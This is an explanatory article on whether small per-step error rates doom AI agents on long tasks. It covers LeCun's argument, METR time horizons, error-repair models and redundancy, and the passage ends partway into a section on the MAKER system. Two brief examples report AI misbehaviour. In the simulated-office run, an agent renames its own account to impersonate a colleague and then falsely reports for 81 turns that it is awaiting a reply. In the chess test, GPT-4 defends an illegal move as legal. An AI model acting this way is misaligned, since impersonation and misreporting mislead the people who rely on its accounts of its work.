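# The exponential error-compounding model of AI agent failure and its critics

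## Why small error rates seem to rule out long tasks

The exponential error-compounding model is one explanation of why AI agents fail at long tasks. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and must get all n steps right, it finishes the task with probability p to the power n. For any p below 1, that probability shrinks towards zero as n grows. The most-cited version is the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument against the language models that drive most current agents, and forecasters now debate a version about whole days or months of work. Some critics think the model is too pessimistic, because agents catch and repair their errors or because only a few steps matter. Others think agents do even worse on long tasks than the model predicts.

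### A task, its steps and a run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. A person might look Alex up, send the question, read the reply, copy the files and start the server. Each of these is a step, which consists of choosing an action and seeing its result. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of actions and results in one attempt at the task.

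In the run that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied. Most of those actions were harmless, but two caused the task to fail.

Real runs usually take a few dozen steps, and sometimes many more. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count one thought, one action and the resulting observation as a step. The runs they collected averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench (fixing real software issues), 33 on TerminalBench (working at a computer's command line) and 10 on BixBench (analysing biological data), and the longest took 200. The runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 29.3 steps on airline and retail tasks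 and 119.7 on SWE-Bench Pro (also coding).

### The arithmetic

If each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance of success drops just below one half at 69 steps.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 120 steps | 1,000 steps | Success drops below 50% at |
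|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.2% | effectively 0 | step 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 30% | 0.004% | step 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 89% | 37% | step 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 90% | step 6,932 |

People who build agents use this calculation on their own systems. In *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on automated workflows that includes a clinical deployment, calls between systems succeeded 97.08% of the time. At that rate, a run of five calls would succeed about 86% of the time, and a run of ten about 74%.

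The multiplication is much older than AI agents. According to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the V-1 missile team of the Second World War built what was probably the first reliability model. It used Erich Pieruschka's theory that n identical elements, each surviving with probability 1/x, all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers often call the general rule Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. It states that the reliability of a system that needs all its parts equals the product of the parts' reliabilities.

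The same formula also gives some reason for optimism, because cutting the error rate tenfold makes the task length an agent can handle about ten times longer. If e is the error rate per step, then p = 1 − e, and the task length n at which success drops to one half satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = ½. This gives n = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − e). For small e the denominator is close to e, so n is about 0.69/e. An agent with a 1% error rate therefore has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

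(The average can mislead here. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, note that a system with a 1% error rate should fail after about 100 steps. That is the mean, 1/e. Half of all runs have already failed by step 69, and a minority that last much longer pull the mean up.)

Requiring high reliability lowers the tolerable error rate more than lengthening the task does. For a 99% chance of finishing a 69-step task, e has to be about 1 in 6,900, roughly 69 times lower than the rate that gives a 50% chance.

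So the formula alone sets no particular limit on task length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that every model must fall below any fixed reliability target on a long enough task, since no model in that study reached perfect per-step reliability on any non-trivial task. This is true under the formula, but "long enough" could mean 14 steps or 7 million. Whether small error rates rule out a given task depends on how fast the per-step error rate e falls.

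### Four assumptions

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are unrecoverable. Using n as the exponent also assumes that all n steps are necessary.

The assumption that every step is necessary is the easiest to overlook. In the office task, the agent has to ask the right colleague, but opening the wrong page of a directory and closing it again does no harm. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Counting every clumsy action as an error would give a much lower p for the same runs. The value of n is also hard to determine. Wang and colleagues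 observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the observed length of a run partly reflects its errors. At 95% success per step, the model predicts 36% success for the same task if n = 20 and under 2% if n = 80.

A constant p means the agent is as reliable on step 100 as on step 1, and as reliable on the steps of long tasks as on those of short ones. The formula still roughly holds when some steps are harder than others. If steps with a 99% success rate alternate with steps with a 95% success rate, each pair multiplies the chance of success by 0.94, so the curve is still exponential, as though every step had a success rate of about 97%. The curve stops being exponential when the average success rate per step changes with task length, for instance because long tasks contain proportionally fewer hard steps or because the agent gets worse as the run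 goes on.

The formula also does not account for agents correcting their errors. Suppose an agent writes faulty code, tests it, sees the test fail and fixes the fault. The user has working code, but the run counts as a failure under pⁿ because one step was faulty.

Steps are independent if success or failure on one carries no information about the next. *GraphFlow* gives two reasons to doubt this for calls between systems. A shared upstream outage can make several calls fail together, and so can a missing authorization at one clinic. In the extreme case where the only source of failure is an outage that blocks every call in 5% of runs, each call fails 5% of the time, but all 20 calls succeed in 95% of runs. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 36%.

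### What an exponential really needs

It is tempting to conclude that showing dependence between steps refutes the model. It doesn't, because an exponential requires less than independence. The chain rule of probability, which holds for any events at all, states that the chance of n successes in a row is

P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × … × P(step n succeeds, given that all earlier steps did).

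If every factor in this product equals 1 − h, the product is (1 − h)ⁿ. Independent steps with a constant p meet this condition, but so do many processes whose steps depend heavily on one another. For example, an agent might err on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on half of all steps afterward. Its errors are clustered and far from independent, but its chance of a clean run is still 0.99ⁿ, because the product doesn't depend on what happens after the first mistake. The exponential does fail in the outage example, where the factors are 0.95, 1, 1, 1 and so on.

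Evidence that mistakes make later mistakes more likely does not contradict the model, as long as no mistakes are repaired. The p in the formula is the success rate on steps with no earlier mistakes, so a test that uses the average over all steps, including those after a mistake, will usually set p too low.

Reliability engineers call h the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. The NIST handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change at the next. The survival curve plots the probability of not yet having failed against run length. If the hazard rate is constant, the curve is exponential and has a half-life, the length at which half the runs have failed. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, and in both cases age does not change the hazard rate. An agent with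 a 1% hazard rate that has completed 69 steps without failing has an even chance of completing the next 69, the same chance it had of completing the first 69.

NIST uses the term "hazard rate" only for things that are not repaired. For a repairable system, which can fail more than once, engineers instead use the rate at which failures occur. An agent's hazard rate therefore has to refer to something that happens at most once in a run, such as the first mistake or the first irreversible failure (after which the run can no longer succeed). These two events can be many steps apart, and a run may contain one without the other.

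### Tokens, tool calls and human minutes

Authors who use pⁿ often count different things as the n steps. In LeCun's version a step is a token, a word or part of a word that a language model produces. Under this version, which Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe and dispute in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a 1% error rate per token means that a 100-token output is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. For Rahman and colleagues a step is a thought with its action and result, and in *GraphFlow* it is a call across a boundary between systems. Meyerson and colleagues count each move in a puzzle as a step, but they take this definition as given and regard how best to divide up a task as an open question.

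Other authors measure task length in human working time. The research organisation METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

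The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't imply that the agent has an even chance of success on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task.

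A time horizon is a half-life only if the agent's hazard rate is constant per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) proposes this after fitting exponentials to METR's data. Under that hypothesis, an hour's work has the same predicted success rate whether an analyst treats it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

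Evidence about how errors compound in one unit, such as tokens, may not apply to another, such as commands or minutes of human work. An agent might issue a correct command 95% of the time and write 500 tokens to produce each one. If errors per token compounded without repair, its token error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. At 1% per token, it would get through a 500-token step less than 1% of the time. But a model can write a false start, notice it, and still issue the right command. The token formula would then be wrong for that model, and the formula for commands could still be right or wrong. Human minutes are even harder to relate to tokens or commands, because no fixed number of agent actions corresponds to a minute and a task that takes a person longer may also be harder.

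How fast e falls also depends on the choice of unit. METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after that paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. Forethought shows that if the horizons at every success rate lengthen by the same factor, the hazard rate must have fallen by that factor, whatever the shape of the survival curve. METR's 50% and 80% horizons grow at nearly the same pace, but METR cautions that they are not fully independent evidence because it reads both from one two-parameter curve.

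If an agent's error rate per step fell at those speeds, cutting it from 1% to 0.07% would take about 27 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. That drop, a factor of about 14, would raise the number of steps the agent has even odds of completing from 69 to 1,000. The calculation treats an agent's step as a minute of human software work, but METR's own figures show that horizons can vary greatly with the kind of work. Horizons for visual computer use, where agents have to perceive what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

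## The case that errors multiply

LeCun's version of the argument uses the smallest of these units, the token. Language models such as GPT-4 are autoregressive: they generate one token at a time and read each new token as part of the input for the next. In March 2023, LeCun argued that this procedure goes wrong over long outputs. He made the argument in his opening statement at a debate announced in NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), and then in four Twitter posts, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces.

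### The tree of correct answers

LeCun pictures every possible text as a path through a tree that branches at each token into all the tokens that could come next. The correct answers to a question occupy a small part of the tree. If e is the probability that any token the model generates leaves that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun accepts that e can be lowered by training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. But he thinks training can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need equally fluent models that aren't autoregressive.

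The small size of the correct part of the tree matters less than the picture suggests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Language models rarely write gibberish because they don't choose tokens at random. A person answering the same question has the same possible texts to choose from. The argument depends on how large e is and whether it stays the same as the answer gets longer.

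The formula also depends on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then adds that this is wrong and the capital is Canberra. If a correct answer can't contain any false statement, the model left the tree at "Sydney", and the formula counts the answer as a failure even though most readers would accept it. If a correct answer can contain a slip and its correction, the model never left the tree, because it could still reach an acceptable ending. By this definition, a model that leaves the tree can never return. Models' ability to correct themselves doesn't refute this version of the formula, and only means that e is lower than the rate of visible slips.

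Neither version shows that long answers are impossible, because the manageable length grows as e falls. In his slides, LeCun concludes that autoregressive models are "doomed", but that conclusion also requires showing that e can't fall as fast as the tasks people want done get longer. His posts make only the weaker claim that e never reaches zero.

### LeCun's later versions

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gave the formula with no conditions and called the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that year that independence between errors was a strong assumption. By September 2025, his slide included the assumption, giving the probability of a correct answer as (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors" (LeCun, 2025). Critics such as MCnad, in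 *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, treat this assumption as the argument's main mistake. LeCun needs only the weaker assumption of a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error, stays the same.

The formula no longer appears in LeCun's slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026). In them he distinguishes two ways to build an agent. One maps the current state directly to an action, with no way to predict the action's effects, and he says that agents based on language models work this way. The other uses a world model to predict the state that would follow from each action, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might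 be dangerous". Fortune (2026) reported that he had made the same point at Davos that January. In September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

This newer argument doesn't predict any particular curve, so data on success by task length can't settle it. It also needs measurements of how well language-model agents predict the results of their actions. LeCun's lecture slides present results for robots that plan with world models, but they don't include those measurements. An agent that writes out a plan before running a command is making some prediction, though it may be a poor one. According to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun also makes an exception for coding and mathematics. That matters because METR's best-known data on long tasks come mainly from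 software.

LeCun's alternative also chains predictions. His planner feeds each predicted state back into the world model to predict the next one, so errors could accumulate there too. He acknowledges that detailed predictions become inaccurate over long ranges, so he proposes a hierarchy in which detailed models look a short way ahead and abstract models look further ahead in less detail. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the higher level plans to get to the airport, and the lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. In the formula, the hierarchy reduces n at each level but doesn't change e.

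### Why one error might lead to another

In his 2023 posts, LeCun also called autoregressive models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". This suggests that a model drifts further off course as it goes, which a constant error rate e doesn't capture. Researchers had already studied this kind of drift in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the expert is a driver who always stays in her lane, the agent never sees how to steer back from the edge of the road. A language model that learns from human writing can have the same problem. If it is annotating a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen has been taken, it has to continue from a position that never occurred.

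In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much loss this can cause. Suppose an agent errs at an average rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the agent sees only situations like those in its training. After that it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it incurs the full loss on every remaining step. If the first mistake comes at step t of a T-step run, the total loss is at most T − t + 1. Multiplying this by ε and summing over all steps gives about εT²/2, and their published bound is εT². Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst-case loss, because the agent has twice as many chances to go wrong and loses about twice as many steps when it does.

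Ross and Bagnell's bound grows with the square of the run's length, whereas LeCun's formula is exponential, but both can describe the same process. The formula gives the chance that a run has no mistakes, while the bound limits the expected cost of the mistakes. The table shows both for an agent that makes its first mistake with probability 0.1% at each step and never recovers.

| Steps in the run | Chance of no mistake | Expected steps lost | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
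|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1,000 |

The exponential is the relevant measure when a single mistake makes the whole result worthless, but the expected loss is more useful when partial work has value, for example if a driver covers most of a route.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) then showed how to reduce the drift. Their method, DAgger, lets the agent act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes with limited additional loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to T.

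Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that even plain copying can do much better than the 2010 bound suggests. The number of demonstrations an agent needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided the total payoff for a run stays within a fixed range and the agent chooses from a limited set of policies that includes the expert's. Intuitively, if one rule governs every step, a demonstration ten times longer contains ten times as many examples of the rule. The error rate per step can then fall about tenfold, which cancels out the extra length. On this account e depends on n, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate a fixed e from short tasks to long ones.

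The result is less favourable for robots and other agents whose actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out. Imitators can avoid it by using more complex policies, such as ones that choose several actions at once, or by learning from more varied demonstrations.

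Language models produce discrete tokens, so Foster, Block and Misra's result is closer to their case. LeCun drew a similar distinction in a debate with DeepMind researcher Adam Brown. According to The Decoder, he said that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite, but fails for the continuous physical world. Neither theorem covers today's agents exactly. Expert demonstrations of month-long projects are scarce, which weakens the optimistic result. But developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own runs, so the agents do encounter the consequences of their mistakes.

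### Long multiplication

In his 2024 and 2025 slides, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They broke each problem into a graph of elementary operations to compare accuracy with the number of operations. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones. After fine-tuning on a large set of multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data and very poor on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues also showed that if every operation has some minimum chance of error, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the problem grows.

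GPT-4's scores fall much faster than the formula predicts. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. If GPT-4 were equally reliable on each product, a score of 59% on the smaller problems would imply about 39% on the larger ones. The model was either less reliable per operation on larger problems or not working through the operations at all. Dziri and colleagues favoured the second explanation, arguing that the models matched patterns from their training data.

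The 2023 scores are now out of date. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, by Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024), trained a model to write out the intermediate steps and then gradually removed them. With this training, GPT-2 Small, a far smaller and older model than GPT-4, multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Choi co-authored both papers. By 2026 LeCun was opening his lecture by asking why AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. The 2023 mathematical result still holds if each operation has a fixed minimum error rate, but the scores of 2023 models can't show what that minimum is.

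### A ceiling that falls with length

Majumdar's June 2026 working paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to give LeCun's claim a more general basis. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. A program with a complete specification has a ceiling of 1, while a poem has a lower one because what counts as good depends partly on readers' tastes, which the prompt doesn't contain.

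Generating output one token at a time can lower the ceiling on reliability further, because after an error the model bases every later token on a corrupted text. Majumdar's upper bound on reliability is exp(−cΣΔₜ), where c is a constant and Δₜ measures how far earlier errors could have shifted what should come next at token t. If the measure compares meanings, a harmless paraphrase adds nothing to the sum, and Δₜ rises above zero only when the text so far has a meaning from which the model can't get back to the right answer. This is close to the stricter sense of leaving LeCun's tree.

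The derivation as printed assumes that the error rate per token is at most ε and concludes that an output of L tokens has at least a 1 − e^(−εL) chance of failure. This doesn't follow, because a model that never erred would satisfy the assumption and never fail. The conclusion requires an error rate of at least ε. With that change, the argument becomes the familiar one that a minimum error rate at every token makes failure almost certain in a long enough output.

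The more original part of Majumdar's argument is that errors spread differently in different tasks. In code, most tokens depend on their neighbours and on a few definitions elsewhere, so an error tends to stay local, whereas an early mistake in a poem can affect everything after it. In Majumdar's example, an output has 1,000 tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the exponent for the poem is about three times the exponent for code. Because the constants are unspecified, the example can be used to rank the two tasks but not to predict a success rate for either. The experiments in the main text compare top benchmark scores and the correlations between tokens in stretches of 32, but they don't measure how accuracy changes with length.

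Majumdar also concludes that checking the output at intermediate steps slows the decline, and that this works much better for code than for poetry. So even in a theory meant to show that errors compound, the rate depends on how easily someone can check the work along the way.

### From tokens to actions

People who build agents usually apply the argument to actions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the way errors build up over a long plan to compound interest. If the hazard rate is constant, a fixed percentage of the runs still on course go wrong at each step, much as interest adds a fixed percentage to a balance. Both effects are easy to underestimate early on. The analogy shows what would happen at a constant rate, but it isn't evidence that agents have one.

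Some practitioners design their systems around this arithmetic. Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, 2024) warns that autonomy brings "the potential for compounding errors" and recommends extensive testing in isolated environments. In *Why I'm Betting Against AI Agents in 2025*, Utkarsh Kanwat (2025) makes the same calculation for 20 steps at 95% reliability each. He says his own software infrastructure agent works because it performs only three to five operations, each of which he can check separately, with rollback points and human confirmation.

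Short workflows seem to be common. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. But cost and legal responsibility are also reasons to keep a person involved, so the figure doesn't show that developers have measured an exponential decline in reliability.

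The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting the only copy of a file. Suppose an agent repairs every reversible mistake it makes, but each run includes five irreversible actions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. About 95% of runs will contain no irreversible error, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000, because the exponent is the number of irreversible actions. That number grows across runs. After 100 runs it reaches 500, and the chance that all of those actions were right is below 1%.

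LeCun's point about foresight also matters most for irreversible actions. An agent that edits a file can look at the result and change it back, so it doesn't need to predict the result well, but it has to predict the result of a payment correctly before sending it. If a human reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong actions before they happen, the chance of getting through all 500 actions without an irreversible error rises from under 1% to about 61%, but someone has to review all 500.

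## The reply that errors can be caught and repaired

A reviewer who stops a wrong payment keeps that error from ruining the run. Agents can sometimes catch and repair their own errors too, which the formula pⁿ leaves out. How much repair changes the prediction depends mostly on how often an error becomes permanent before a reviewer or the agent fixes it.

### An exchange on LessWrong

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a defence of LeCun's argument by a commenter called Razied. Razied argues that, as in imitation learning, a model's own mistakes take it further and further from the text it learned from. Correcting this drift, in Razied's view, would require a collection of models' mistakes, each followed by the right continuation, many times larger than the internet. The post replies that a model may need much less data, because it can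 remove mistakes before they grow if it learns to correct small deviations.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that LeCun was "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works". In inner monologue, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can reach a wrong interim answer, notice the problem and correct the answer. The probability of error then rises and falls, which could not happen if errors only accumulated.

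Gwern's point refutes the formula if e is the rate of visible slips, but on the stricter reading of LeCun's tree, it only shows that e is lower than that rate.

Razied accepted that inner monologue refutes the claim that factual errors only increase, but defended the separate claim that a model's text becomes ever less like human text. If the model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of human writers, a typical n-token text from the model is less probable as human writing than a typical human text of the same length. The ratio between the two probabilities is about e^(−τn), where e is the base of natural logarithms and τ measures the difference per token. If τ is 0.01, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 1 in 22,000. Razied concluded that in long texts the model has to continue from situations its training never covered.

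The post's author answered that comparing the probabilities of long sequences almost always produces an exponential like this. Two novelists with slightly different habits would also diverge exponentially, and both could write good novels. The important question is whether each step makes sense given what came before. Razied's derivation also assumes that a model's text is less predictable than human text. A model that always chooses the most likely next word can produce text more predictable than most human writing, and the ratio would then move in the opposite direction.

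Razied also tested the argument on chess. GPT-4 played a strong chess program, and its instructions were to analyse the position before each move and then check that the move was legal. Razied reported that it played decent, legal chess for about 30 moves. Then it lost track of the pieces, suggested three illegal moves, chose one, and explained why it was supposedly legal. The check failed because it relied on the same mistaken picture of the board as the move. An ordinary chess program keeps its own record of the position and would have rejected the move.

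### A run with three states

Wang and colleagues give a small model that has room for both Gwern's repairs and Razied's derailments. At each step, a run is in one of three states. It is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent could still repair, and failed if it can no longer succeed. Three probabilities govern how it moves between them:

- A clean run picks up an error with probability q at each step.
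- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, and fails for good with probability b. Otherwise it stays contaminated.
- A failed run stays failed.

Take q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05. The run starts clean, and after one step it is clean with probability 97% and contaminated with probability 3%. The second step gives:

- clean: 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 94.84%
- contaminated: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 5.01%
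- failed: 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%

After 100 steps, about 58% of runs are clean, 6% are contaminated and 36% have failed. If the agent never repairs anything (r = 0), only about 5% are clean, 6% are contaminated and 89% have failed. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 therefore lifts the share of runs that haven't failed from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them on any agent.

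| Repair rate r | Survive 100 steps | Survive 1,000 steps | Long-run chance of failing per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | effectively 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 31% | effectively 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 0.02% | 0.88% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 1.0% | 0.46% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 7.5% | 0.26% |

Repair changes how many runs recover after an error, but not how many avoid errors altogether. Whatever r is, only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of runs get through 100 steps without an error.

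The last column stays above zero because each error has some chance of becoming permanent. A contaminated run is eventually either repaired or fails, and the chance that it fails is b/(r + b). With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, this is one in six. Errors arrive at a rate of q = 3% per step, so runs fail at a rate of about qb/(r + b) = 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.5% per step. The exact figure, 0.46%, is a little lower because an already contaminated run can't pick up a fresh error.

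So as long as b is above zero, survival still decays exponentially. After about ten steps, the chance of surviving shrinks by roughly 0.46% per step, as it would for an agent that made unrepairable errors at that rate. Repair makes the effective error rate about six and a half times smaller than the original 3%, but the curve has the same shape as LeCun's. Lowering b helps as much as raising r, and sometimes more. If only 0.5% of contaminated runs failed at each step, survival at 100 steps would rise from 64% to 95%.

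If b is exactly zero, the exponential disappears. Runs keep moving between clean and contaminated, but the shares settle when the clean share times q equals the contaminated share times r. The clean share is then r/(q + r), here 0.25/0.28, or 89%. It gets close to that level within about ten steps and stays there, so a 10,000-step run is as likely to end clean as a 20-step one.

Even if an agent never takes an irrevocable action such as sending a payment, b can be above zero, because an error that nobody notices is never repaired and so amounts to a failure for the user. If the agent repairs most errors but can't detect one in a hundred, undetectable errors arrive at about 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 per step, and the chance of a good result halves roughly every 2,300 steps. Running out of time or money during repairs can have the same effect. The real value of r has to be measured, and it can be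 low. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate, no agent's response fully removed the error.

### Testing repair against the formula

Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but in May 2026 proposed an experiment to test its assumptions. A language model would work with a hard checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the formal language Lean, and could go back and try again whenever the checker rejected a step. Miranda would then measure success at different output lengths and compare how well the results fit LeCun's formula and a two-state chain, in which a run that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. If the chain fits better, the formula is a poor description of the systems people use. Miranda has stated the hypothesis but has not reported any results.

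The two-state chain is the three-state model with b set to zero, so it predicts a plateau. A plateau would be strong evidence against LeCun's formula, but an exponential decline would be harder to interpret, because an agent that makes errors on 3% of steps and repairs most of them would produce almost the same curve as one that makes errors on 0.46% of steps and repairs none. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to run the same model with and without the checker. Miranda argues that this is the comparison that matters, rather than the one between autoregressive models and LeCun's alternatives.

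A month later, the draft post *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) called the formula "a motivation, not a theorem" and offered another explanation of why language models do well on long outputs. Miranda's hypothesis is that the leading labs have pushed the error rate e down with more data, computing power and training, until the length a model can manage, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeds what users need. Miranda's evidence is that a person had to supervise nearly every step a model took in 2022, whereas runs of many steps are routine by 2026. Better repair would have produced the same change. If repair was the main cause, a good checker might be a cheaper way to lengthen runs for a developer who can't afford to train a larger model.

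With a perfect checker and free retries, per-step reliability affects only the number of attempts a task takes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time needs on average 1/0.95 = 1.05 attempts per step, so it always completes a 1,000-step task, in about 1,053 attempts on average. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong steps, the chance of success again falls exponentially with the number of steps. About 0.5% of accepted steps are then wrong, and the chance that all 1,000 are right is below 1%. Lean is close to a perfect checker for proofs, but few office tasks have a comparable checker.

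### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

When no checker knows the right answer, a designer can still compare several attempts. Engineers faced this problem in the early days of computing, when components often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes give the wrong output.

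The simplest method is to run three copies of a component and take the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and their faults are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, since at least two copies must be wrong at once. But the part that counts the votes can also fail, which can undo the benefit. Von Neumann avoided this by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires, so that no individual wire has to be right. The bundle carries a 1 if nearly all its wires do, and a 0 if very few do. Each component becomes a small network that takes in bundles and puts out bundles.

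Faults still build up in the bundles, so the design needs what Gacs (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, calls a restoring unit. If a small enough minority of the wires in a bundle disagree with the rest, the unit outputs a bundle in which fewer wires disagree. With these units, a circuit that would need N perfect components needs on the order of N log N unreliable ones. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, sum up the result by saying that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

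Long computations remain practical because the number of copies needed of each part grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. A circuit of a million components needs only about twice as many copies of each part as a circuit of a thousand. The proof assumes that faults are rare enough and independent of one another.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. Their system, MAKER, made no errors in solving a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution has 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In earlier tests cited in the paper, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five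 or six disks, and almost never with more.

MAKER gives each move to a separate call of the language model. The call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move wasn't of that disk. Otherwise, the model makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The call doesn't include the thousands of moves before the previous one, so earlier text can't distract the model.

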